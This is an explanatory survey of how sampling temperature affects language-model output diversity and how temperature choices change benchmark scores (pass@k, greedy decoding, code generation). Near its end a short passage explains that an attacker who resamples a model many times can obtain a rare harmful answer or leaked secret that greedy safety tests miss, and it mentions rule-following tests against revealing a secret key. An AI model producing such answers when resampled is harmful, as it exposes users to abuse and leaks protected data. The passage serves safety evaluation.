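People often describe temperature as a creativity setting. To test this, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate stories that a model had written at different temperatures (*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*). People rated stories from higher temperatures as slightly more novel and slightly less coherent. Both effects were only about twice their standard errors, so they were barely distinguishable from chance.

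Li and colleagues ran twelve open models from 2023 and 2024 at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, and used GPT-3.5 to score the models' stories on a checklist covering fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. In models with 6 billion parameters or more, scores peaked around T=1.3 and dropped at about 1.7. Smaller models' scores had already declined markedly at T=1. Each score reflects an old model's judgment of one story's creativity, so ten very similar stories could all score well.

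A more exact test is to ask for something random, because the right amount of variety is then known. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 such tasks, which include giving a random number from a Poisson distribution with an average of 18, shuffling a list of three words, and giving a possible output of a program that uses random numbers. Each task is put to a model 100 separate times, and the answers are compared with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. The model passes a task if a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds no clear mismatch, and an ordinary random number generator passes every task. Answers fail if they vary too little or in the wrong way.

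The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models passed at five temperatures, averaged over tasks posed as text and tasks posed as code.

| Temperature | Nemotron-3 Super (120 billion parameters) | Ministral-3 (3 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 20.0% | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 34.2% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| 1.2 | 39.6% | 19.3% | 7.8% |
| 1.5 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

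Raising the temperature from near-greedy decoding to T=1 multiplied the first two models' scores by more than six, but neither improved further above T=1.2. Abaskohi and colleagues single out OLMo-3 as an exception because its answers stayed far from the true range at every temperature. On a measure that is sensitive to extreme values, its error was about 28, compared with about 7 for the other two models. (The paper describes this error as rising slightly with temperature, but the published figures fall slightly, from 28.4 to 27.5.) Temperature can't help much if the model's underlying distribution is wrong. Higher temperatures spread the answers out, but a third measure, of how far the overall shape of the answers' distribution is from the true one, got worse in all three models.

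Some strong models vary their answers very little even at T=1, where sampling follows their probabilities exactly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling tasks at that setting, although the lists had at most five elements.

Open-ended questions show a similar pattern. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) gave reasoning models 100 questions with no single right answer and collected 15 answers to each at T=0.6. A separate model grouped functionally equivalent answers. Qwen3-8B's 15 answers to a question formed only about 4.3 groups on average.

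They then had the model reason in other languages by starting its chain of thought with a phrase such as "Okay, the user is asking" in the chosen language, and switched it back to English for the final answer. Reasoning in Hebrew raised the average to 6.2 groups, and using a different language for each of the 15 answers raised it to 6.6. Output quality, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, fell by about one point out of 100 on average when the model reasoned in a language other than English.

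Xu and Zhang also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 with the same model. Diversity rose with temperature both in English alone and with mixed languages, and combining the two methods increased it further. Mixing languages at T=1 gave about as much diversity as using English alone at T=2. The comparison covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Temperature had even less effect on answers to questions about values. Xu and Zhang took multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and measured how evenly 15 answers spread over the options, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 changed the scores of three Qwen3 models by −1.0, +1.1 and +3.5 points. Mixing languages raised them by 19.0, 16.8 and 10.3 points. A fourth model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained 7.8 points from the higher temperature and 21.0 from mixing languages.

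### Why independent answers cluster

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes a user who presses the regenerate button ten times and gets ten different texts that often express the same idea in slightly different words. The model writes each answer without access to the others, so it can't deliberately avoid repeating an idea.

Suppose a model has eleven ideas for answering a question. It uses the most likely one with probability 0.9 and each of the other ten with probability 0.01. Ten independent answers will all use the most likely idea 35% of the time, and on average they will contain about two different ideas. If a higher temperature lowers the top probability to 0.7 and raises the others to 0.03 each, the average rises to about 3.6. A person who could see the earlier answers and wanted to avoid repeats would produce ten different ideas.

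Temperature acts on tokens, and most choices between tokens are choices of phrasing. A model can suggest a walk by a river in many different ways, so raising the temperature changes the wording far more often than it changes the activity. This is probably why wording starts to vary at lower temperatures than meaning does.

If independence between answers is the problem, conditioning each answer on earlier ones should help, and in UnpredictaBench it usually did. Abaskohi and colleagues asked for ten values per response instead of one, and merged the lists until they had 100 values. The pass rate rose by 17 percentage points for Nemotron-3 Super, 14 for Ministral-3 and 18 for OLMo-3. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 had added only 3 points for OLMo-3. Lists of 35 values worked less well than lists of ten for Nemotron-3 Super and Ministral-3. The weakest model tested, a Llama with 1 billion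 parameters, lost about a fifth of its pass rate with lists of ten and about three quarters with lists of 35.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* instead describes a method that samples a large pool of answers as usual and then picks a small set from it. The probability of picking a set depends on how good its answers are and how much their embeddings differ in direction, so the method almost never picks a set containing two near-copies. In the sorting example, it favours one quicksort, one mergesort and one other algorithm over three quicksorts. But it can only choose from answers in the pool, so an idea that the model almost never produces will usually still be missing.

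### Diversity lost in training

A base model is a language model trained to predict text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally is trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic reward.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a copy of the model at every stage. The Think line learns to reason at length before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each of 15 kinds of task, they sampled 16 answers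 per prompt at T=0.6 with top-p at 0.95, removed any reasoning, and compared the final answers.

| Line | After imitating examples | After learning from pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

Each figure is the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained, averaged over the tasks. Imitating examples removed 62% of that diversity in the Think line. Think and Instruct lost diversity at different stages but ended with nearly the same share.

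Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep first drop in diversity to its training examples, which came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained to imitate a narrow set of answers learns to give less varied answers. The Instruct line drew on more sources and kept more diversity at that stage, but it also started from the already narrowed Think model and trained on answers without reasoning. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the number of teachers.

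The wording of the answers didn't narrow in the same way. For story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories were more varied in wording but more similar in content. Some of the base model's low lexical score may come from looping, since the measure also counts repeats within a story. Karouzos and colleagues also computed an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 1.3 in the finished Think model, which limits what a user can gain from taking many attempts at a problem.

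The finished models lost diversity but gave better answers. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. On GSM8K, the Think model answered 93% of questions correctly on its first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 50% to 61% for the RL-Zero models, which had kept their diversity.

Some of the diversity lost in post-training was variety among wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than a tenth of the lost diversity was variety among correct programs. The share was around 60% on mathematics problems and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions about format. Whether post-training removes useful diversity therefore depends heavily on the task. Stories and questions of opinion have no wrong answers, so a loss of diversity there can't be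 explained by the removal of errors.

Turning off the Think models' reasoning mostly did not restore diversity. The exception in the published figures is summarization, where semantic diversity roughly doubled but summary quality dropped sharply.

Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended settings of T=1 and top-p 0.7 to check that their choice of T=0.6 hadn't distorted the comparison. Moving from those settings to T=0.6 and top-p 0.95 lowered semantic diversity by 11% on average, far less than the 62% lost in training. Lowering the temperature alone would probably have reduced diversity by more than 11%, because the higher top-p lets more tokens through and so adds back some variety. On one summarization task, diversity was higher at the T=0.6 settings.

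Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes to sampling alone can't restore the lost diversity. They didn't run the post-trained models at higher temperatures, so their experiment doesn't test this directly. Xu and Zhang's results partly support the conclusion. Post-trained Qwen3-8B's answers did become more diverse as the temperature rose to T=2, but mixing languages made them about as diverse at T=1.

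The temperature formula shows why it is hard to restore variety by raising the temperature once post-training has narrowed a model's outputs. Suppose that, at the point that sets a story's direction, post-training has left the most likely token with a probability of about 99.9%, one sensible alternative with 0.1%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens with 0.01% between them. At T=2, the ratio between any two probabilities becomes its square root. The alternative rises to only 1.6%, while the nonsensical tokens together rise to 49% because there are so many of them. A truncation rule applied after the temperature can remove the nonsense, but min-p with its threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability would remove the alternative too. A base model that gave the two sensible tokens 60% and 40% would not need a higher temperature to vary its stories.

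### The cost of a wrong token

A higher temperature makes every token choice in an answer more random, including those where only one token is right. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a school mathematics problem about the price of sports gear. Llama-3.1-8B had worked out the first prices and reached the words "So the cleats cost". With greedy decoding, it wrote 20 and went on to the correct total of 115. When it sampled 30 instead, it could not go back and change the number, so it continued with "30 - 20 = 10" to make the 30 fit and arrived at 105.

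Troshin and colleagues call the danger at such a point sampling risk. They measure it as the accuracy of finishing the answer greedily from that point, minus the average accuracy when the next token is sampled and the rest is greedy. If the greedy answer is correct and 5% of sampled tokens would make it wrong, the risk is 0.05. An answer with ten such points would stay correct only about 60% of the time. In a story, by contrast, most alternative words are as good as the first choice.

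A spread of probability over several tokens may mean that they are all acceptable or that the model is uncertain which is right, and the spread alone doesn't fully distinguish the two cases. Troshin and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, the risk that sampling will cause an error. Their method, selective sampling, uses greedy decoding where the predicted risk is high and samples with min-p everywhere else. On three sets of mathematics problems, it gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than min-p alone, with a small advantage up to T=0.5 and a larger one at higher temperatures. They measured diversity by distinct n-grams among correct answers, so the added variety may lie mostly in the wording.

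A truncation rule that works well at any temperature would be a simpler remedy than the classifier, which needs training on problems with checkable answers. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024) claims that min-p is such a rule. Min-p's threshold depends on the probability of the most likely token, so it excludes more tokens when that probability is high and fewer when it is low. People rated texts generated with min-p and top-p at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the paper reports higher ratings for min-p in both quality and diversity. On an automated test of creative writing, it reports the best results with min-p at a temperature of 1.5.

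Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the original ratings, which also covered basic sampling without truncation. They focused on the looser truncation settings because min-p was supposed to offer high diversity without a loss of quality. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each of two alternatives on two ratings at three temperatures, to see whether min-p scored higher. In almost all settings, the ratings didn't distinguish min-p from the alternatives. The raters' written comments didn't show a preference for min-p either.

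This removes the main human evidence that min-p avoids the trade-off between quality and diversity. It doesn't prove that the rules are equally good, because a small group of raters can miss a real difference. Troshin and colleagues also compared min-p, top-p, top-k and two other rules by plotting accuracy against diversity on mathematics problems. The curves mostly coincided, and no rule was clearly best.

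### A benchmark that rewards new answers

Most benchmarks give no extra credit for a second correct answer, but AidanBench, released in 2024, rewards diversity. It asks a model each open-ended question repeatedly, includes the model's earlier answers in the prompt, and counts how many new and coherent answers the model gives before it runs out. One might therefore expect a low temperature to reduce the score.

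Temperature apparently can change a model's benchmark score. Durner's *LLM Benchmarks* reports an experiment by the developer Sam Paech in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 189 at T=0 and averaged 227 at T=0.3 and 266 at T=0.7. The average at T=0.7 is 41% higher than the score at T=0, with no change to the model or the questions. A version of the benchmark's code from around that time used T=0 by default.

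At T=0, GPT-4o-mini scored far above the minimum, averaging between seven and eight acceptable answers to each of the 25 questions without any random sampling. Greedy decoding can do this because each new answer changes the prompt for the next one. Durner cautions that so few questions leave room for chance, especially at higher temperatures, and gives no spread for the averages. The order of the three scores fits the other evidence on temperature and diversity, but the size of the gain could be quite different with another model or set of questions.

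## What a score at one temperature says about capability

GPT-4o-mini's AidanBench results show that a score at one temperature does not directly measure what a model can do. How misleading the score is depends on what "capability" means. Researchers use the word for at least four quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four quantities

When a model answers benchmark items at a fixed temperature above zero, each item has a success probability p, the chance that one sampled answer is correct.

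| Quantity | What it measures | Averaged over items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy score | Whether the greedy answer is correct | 1 or 0 |
| Sampled pass@1 | The chance that one sampled answer is correct | p |
| Pass@k | The chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ |
| Reliability, or pass^k | The chance that all k sampled answers are correct | pᵏ |

If each answer is right with probability p, then k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k, the probability that at least one is right, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently.

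People use the name pass@1 for both of the first two quantities, which causes confusion. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defines it as the average success rate under sampling, while *AGPO* (2026) treats it as approximately the accuracy of greedy decoding. The two quantities can differ widely, as an example below shows.

### Estimating them from a limited number of answers

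Nobody knows an item's true success probability, so evaluators have to estimate it. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per item and count the items with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, drew a larger number of answers, n, and counted the correct ones, c. They then calculated

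1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

If a model answers an item ten times and gets it right three times, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@5 for this item is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's pass@5 is the average of these estimates over all items. Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per item for values of k up to 100.

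Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.83 in this example, but this estimate of pass@k is too low on average. Suppose an item has p = 0.5, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and two answers are drawn. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, exactly one is right half the time, and both are right a quarter of the time. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.75. The substitution gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 0.625.

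The matching estimator for reliability is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets of k answers that contain only correct ones. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its estimated pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the trials include a success. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight contains no failures.

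*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to support this. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. With ten trials, the estimator can only take the values 0, 2.2%, 20% and 100%, and it is right only on average over many repetitions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, plots (c/n)ᵏ instead, although this is biased, because the estimator always gives zero when there are fewer than k successes.

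### Zero or one at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the model normally gives the same answer to an item on every run, so the item scores 0 or 1, whatever its success probability when sampled. Repeating the question therefore adds no information, and all four quantities are equal.

Suppose a model's sampled success probabilities on three items are 0.85, 0.40 and 0.02, and it solves only the first with greedy decoding. Suppose also that on three other items its probability is 0.6 each, and it solves all three with greedy decoding.

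| Items | Greedy score | Sampled pass@1 | Pass@100 | All of 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.40 and 0.02 | 33% | 42% | 96% | 15% |
| 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 8% |

On the mixed items, the greedy score is somewhat below the average success rate and far below pass@100, but more than twice the reliability over five answers. On the 0.6 items, greedy decoding overstates the average success rate by 40 percentage points. Such a wide spread of probabilities occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their Codex model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

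Greedy decoding resembles rounding the probability of a correct answer on each item to 0 or 1, but it doesn't round consistently, as the two-token example in the first section showed. If it solved exactly the items with a probability above 0.5, it would overstate the success rate of a model that is usually right and understate that of a model that is usually wrong.

### The argument for underestimation

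The claim that testing at temperature 0 understates what models can do needs four premises:

1. Capability includes what a model can produce, not only its default answer.
2. Greedy decoding shows only one path through the model's possible answers.
3. Correct answers often lie on other paths.
4. Someone using the model could find them.

### Whether a rare success counts

The case for counting more than a model's default answer rests on the difference between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that a failure in performance doesn't necessarily mean the competence is missing. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) also separates tests that report raw performance from tests meant to infer the abilities behind it. A model that solves an item in 40% of samples but fails it under greedy decoding seems to have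 some ability that its greedy score doesn't reflect.

But a model can also be right by luck. As long as p is above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so with enough attempts a model will almost certainly solve any problem it has any chance of solving. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems. One set of probability problems has only 30 different answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in the set within 8,192 attempts. Picking one of the 30 answers at random would give a pass@100 of 97%. Luck matters even more on multiple-choice questions, where 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason.

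*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account of capability, which also excludes lucky guesses. On their view, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model with a 0.02 probability of success on an item fails this test, however many attempts it gets.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of items that a model solves with a probability of at least τ, which makes the required reliability explicit. They compare a model A that solves every item half the time with a model B that always solves half the items and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per item, A solves nearly all the items and B still solves half. At τ = 0.8, however, Cover@τ is zero for A and 50% for B.

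They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. All thresholds count equally at k = 1, but at k = 100 more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@100 measures almost nothing except whether the model ever succeeds.

The choice of threshold can considerably change a model's apparent ability. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of OMEGA problem that differed from the training problems. It solved 14.9% of them with a probability of at least 0.2, but only 1.1% with a probability of at least 0.8. After reinforcement learning with KL-Cov, it solved 33.6% and 23.3% at the same thresholds. On the probability problems, however, the original model overtook the trained versions when given enough attempts.

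Another response to lucky guesses is to count an answer only if its reasoning is sound. The metric CoT-Pass@k uses a judge model to check the chain of thought. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the judges by inserting errors into the reasoning and found that this barely changed how often they approved it. Their approval depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer.

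A threshold seems the better solution, and part of the underestimation claim still holds under it. In the mixed example, the model covers two of the three items at τ = 0.2, but only one counts towards its greedy score. At τ = 0.8 it covers one, the same as the greedy score. For the three items with a probability of 0.6, coverage at τ = 0.8 is zero and the greedy score is 100%. Lucky guesses also matter less when there are many possible answers. A random program will hardly ever pass a good set of tests, whereas a random number may well match the solution to a mathematics problem.

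### Whether one path is enough

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) shows only one output for each prompt. Its defenders can argue that this output is the model's best guess, so there is little reason to look at others.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable whole answer, and even that answer is not always the best guess. Aboulalaâ explains that choosing the most probable answer makes sense only if every text other than one exact target is equally wrong. Suppose a model can phrase the correct answer in eight ways, each with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer in one way, with probability 0.2. The most probable text is wrong, but a sampled answer is right 80% of the time.

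A single sampled answer, like a greedy one, shows only one of the answers the model could give, but the two methods differ when evaluators average over many items. Sampling at T=1 without truncation draws whole answers with exactly the probabilities the model assigns to them, as Aboulalaâ shows. One sample per item therefore gives an estimate of pass@1 that is noisy but right on average. The greedy score isn't generally right on average as an estimate of the sampled success rate, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't remove the difference.

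### How often correct answers lie elsewhere

Other paths can lead to both correct and wrong answers, and experiments are needed to show whether the correct ones are common. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of both kinds of answer. Its benchmark, RuLES, tells a model to obey rules such as never revealing a secret key, and a short program checks whether the model's replies break them. The researchers ran each of 1,695 test cases 32 times on the base version of Llama-2 7B at several temperatures.

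The average pass rate was highest under greedy decoding and fell steadily as the temperature rose, ending 12.4% lower at T=0.9. But over 32 attempts at each case at T=0.9, the model failed only 266 cases every time. It passed 224 every time and had mixed results on the other 1,205. It therefore passed 84% of all cases at least once, including most of those it sometimes failed.

Some of those passes were probably luck. For rules that forbid revealing something, the program looks for an exact match, so if the password is "Open Sesame", a reply containing "open sesame" passes. A garbled reply at a high temperature could pass for the same reason. Llama-2 7B is an old, small model, and base models vary their answers more than most assistants do, so the share of mixed results may be much smaller today.

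### Whether anyone could find them

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k answers. Their example of someone without an oracle is a programmer using autocomplete, who has no tests to run and wants to see one suggestion. A correct answer among 99 wrong ones is of little use without a way to tell which one is correct.

Mu and colleagues used the RuLES benchmark's own checking program as an oracle to pick the best of 32 replies from Llama-2 7B. This raised the model's score by about 3.3 points, from 6.1 to roughly 9.4 out of 10. They expect a smaller gain in a real application, which would have to use a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

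Some tasks have verifiers. A programmer with a test suite can test many candidate programs, and a proof checker can reject wrong proofs automatically. Without a verifier, a user can sometimes take the most common answer, a method called majority voting. Voting helps only if the model already gives the correct answer more often than any other. On a question with two possible answers, taking the majority of nine samples raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.73, but lowers it from 0.4 to 0.27.

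The objection that a user gets only one answer is a good reason to reject pass@k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes pass@1 as what a user would experience from a single query. But the objection supports greedy decoding only if the user's application runs at temperature 0. If the application samples, the relevant figure is sampled pass@1 at the application's settings. On the three items with a probability of 0.6, a model with a perfect greedy score would give that user a wrong answer 40% of the time.

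### The experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS*

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the underestimation argument. It responds to work by Thinking Machines Lab on making a model's output exactly repeatable. Joshi and colleagues accept that repeatable output is useful for finding bugs, but argue that a model is a distribution over answers and that one fixed answer hides most of its competence. They also claim that emergent abilities, which smaller models seem to lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly, vanish under greedy decoding.

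In their experiment on emergent abilities, Joshi and colleagues used BESSTIE, a collection of reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, Indian and British English. Open models saw four or eight labelled examples in the prompt, then judged whether a new text was positive or negative, or whether it was sarcastic. The researchers compared the greedy label with the majority label among 16 samples. They report that the majority label was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the greedy label for most models and tasks. For LLaMA-3 70B, the gain was about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

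This comparison changes two things at once, because the 16 answers are both sampled and combined by a vote. Their description of Mistral-7B suggests that most of the gain came from voting, since it shrank towards zero with fewer than four samples. They also write that voting can approach certainty when a single sample has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 of being right. Their formula requires at least half the votes to be correct, so this is true only above 0.5. A correct answer with less than half the votes can still win on a three-way question if the wrong votes split, but not on a two-way question such as sarcasm.

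The results also provide little evidence about emergence. Testing that claim requires an ability that, as models get larger, appears suddenly under sampling but not under greedy decoding. The reported gains occur in both small and large models, and one of the largest models gains least on sentiment. A better score from 16 votes shows that voting helps, but it doesn't show that an ability was missing at temperature 0.

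The instruction-following experiment used InstruSum, where the task is to summarize a news article while meeting requirements for length, content and style. Automatic checks and a judge model gave each summary five scores, and a summary succeeded if all five were high enough. The models generated one greedy summary and eight sampled ones at T=0.7, from which the researchers picked the best.

| Model | Greedy success | Success of the best of 8 |
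|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×22B | 49% | 68% |
| LLaMA-3 | 48% | 64% |
| Gemma-2 | 45% | 58% |
| Vicuna-7B | 33% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 30% | 35% |

Joshi and colleagues picked the winning summary with the same scores that define success. One of these scores measures agreement with a human-written summary, which someone who needs a summary wouldn't have. The second column is therefore close to pass@8 with an oracle. The published results don't include a success rate for a single sampled summary, although the paper lists this among the settings tested, so we can't tell whether sampling helped or hurt before the selection. If every item were equally hard and the selection never missed a success, a 12% success rate per sample would be enough to produce LLaMA-3's 64%.

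It is also unclear which of these numbers are measurements. The caption of the chart showing how BESSTIE accuracy grows with the number of votes contains the word "Placeholder". The caption of a table on mathematical and commonsense reasoning refers to "simulated values", and the safety results refer to "our simulations". The reported gains are also inconsistent. LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy on a sentiment task supposedly rises from about 55% to 75%, but its gain on sentiment is 6 points in another figure. On InstruSum, the largest gains are 10 to 13 points in the text, but the table implies gains of 16 for LLaMA-3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B. These results should not count as evidence for the size of any effect.

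The paper's categories are more useful than its figures. A collapsed failure is an item the model gets wrong with greedy decoding but right in at least one sample. A brittle success is an item it gets right with greedy decoding but in fewer than 30% of samples. Collapsed failures make the greedy score too low as a measure of pass@k, and brittle successes make it too high as a measure of average accuracy or reliability. Reporting both would show errors in each direction, although Joshi and colleagues emphasize underestimation.

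Their argument about safety testing rests on the pass@k formula, so it also holds without the simulated results. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 1% of samples and its greedy answer is harmless, a greedy test will miss the risk, but someone who asks 16 times has a 15% chance of getting a harmful answer. A rare success does matter here, and the attacker may be able to spot it just by reading the answers. Anyone can recognize abuse or a leaked password, but an attacker may be unable to tell working technical instructions from plausible wrong ones.

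## Code generation and other tasks with many attempts

A rare success is useful if the user can recognize it, which is often easy in programming. A programmer can run a hundred candidate programs against unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for given inputs, and keep any that pass. Much of the research on temperature and repeated attempts therefore uses code. These studies consistently find that testing a model at a very low temperature misses much of what it can solve in many attempts. Researchers disagree about whether to use one higher temperature or a mixture of several.

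### Why unit tests suit repeated sampling

Researchers used to grade generated code mainly by comparing its text with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs can do the same job, and found that wrong programs from their own model often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They instead ran each program against unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval. A correct program passes these tests however it is written, so a higher temperature doesn't lower the score merely by changing variable names or the order of steps.

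Users seldom have a complete set of tests, but a partial set can be enough. Chen and colleagues showed this on APPS, a collection of programming problems whose descriptions each include three example inputs with their correct outputs. Their model, Codex, wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and they kept only those that produced the correct output for all three. On introductory problems, a program from this filtered set was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for an unfiltered one. A perfect verifier choosing from all 1,000 programs would have reached 25.0%.

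Most of the benefit of making many attempts disappears without tests to identify a correct program. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose from 100 attempts. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which needs no tests, solved 44.5%.

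### The best temperature depends on the number of attempts

Codex was a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public Python code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues had it write 200 programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems and calculated pass@k at several temperatures. For the model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 (72.3% in the paper's results table). These scores are now only of historical interest, but for many later models the best temperature is also higher when more attempts are allowed.

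A made-up benchmark of two problems shows why the best temperature can change:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the easy problem in one attempt | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of solving the hard problem in one attempt | 0.1% | 3% |
| Average score, one attempt | 45% | 37% |
| Average score, 100 attempts | 55% | 98% |

With one attempt, the high temperature loses more on the easy problem than it gains on the hard one. With 100 attempts, the model will solve the easy problem at either temperature, so only the hard one affects which temperature does better. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between exploration (searching more broadly for solutions) and exploitation (using what the model already assigns high probability).

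The shift was larger for Codex-S, where Chen and colleagues used T=0 for pass@1 and T=1 for pass@100. They suggest Codex-S's extra training had narrowed its distribution, so it needed a higher temperature to produce equally varied programs. This fits the later evidence that post-training makes a model's answers more alike.

### A setting that wins once and loses over 100 attempts

Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, tested a later Codex model on HumanEval at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They also varied the prompt, for example by translating the problem into French, removing words or naming a famous programmer as the author. For each combination they collected 100 programs per problem.

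The best combination for a single attempt was T=0 with the word "Complexity" added to the end of the problem description. The researchers left the comment open after this word so that the model would complete it before writing code. The table shows how this prompt performed at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.7% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 72.5% | 86.0% |
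| 0.4 | 46.5% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| 0.6 | 43.0% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 70.7% | 96.3% |

The default setting (the original prompt at T=1) solved 22.4% of problems with one attempt and 98.8% with 100. With 100 attempts, the setting that was best for one attempt scored 42.68 percentage points lower than the default. Temperature accounts for almost all of this gap, since that setting's "Complexity" prompt reached 96.3% at T=1.

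Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.2 lowered pass@1 by less than 3 points and raised pass@100 by 30. At T=0, 100 attempts solved only about six more problems than one did, and even that gain must come from unintended randomness.

Changing the prompt can also vary the outputs. When Döderlein and colleagues picked the best prompt for each problem in hindsight, a single attempt at T=0 solved 75% of the problems. A user couldn't know in advance which prompt to pick, but could try them all if tests were available. Extra attempts can therefore be useful even with greedy decoding, provided each uses a different prompt.

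A temperature can be too high even when a model gets many attempts. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) released PolyCoder, a family of three small code models, and tested it on HumanEval at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. Low temperatures were generally best for pass@1 and higher ones for pass@100. But for the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, T=0.8 lowered pass@100. Their explanation is that a very high temperature makes a capable model's programs too varied to be correct.

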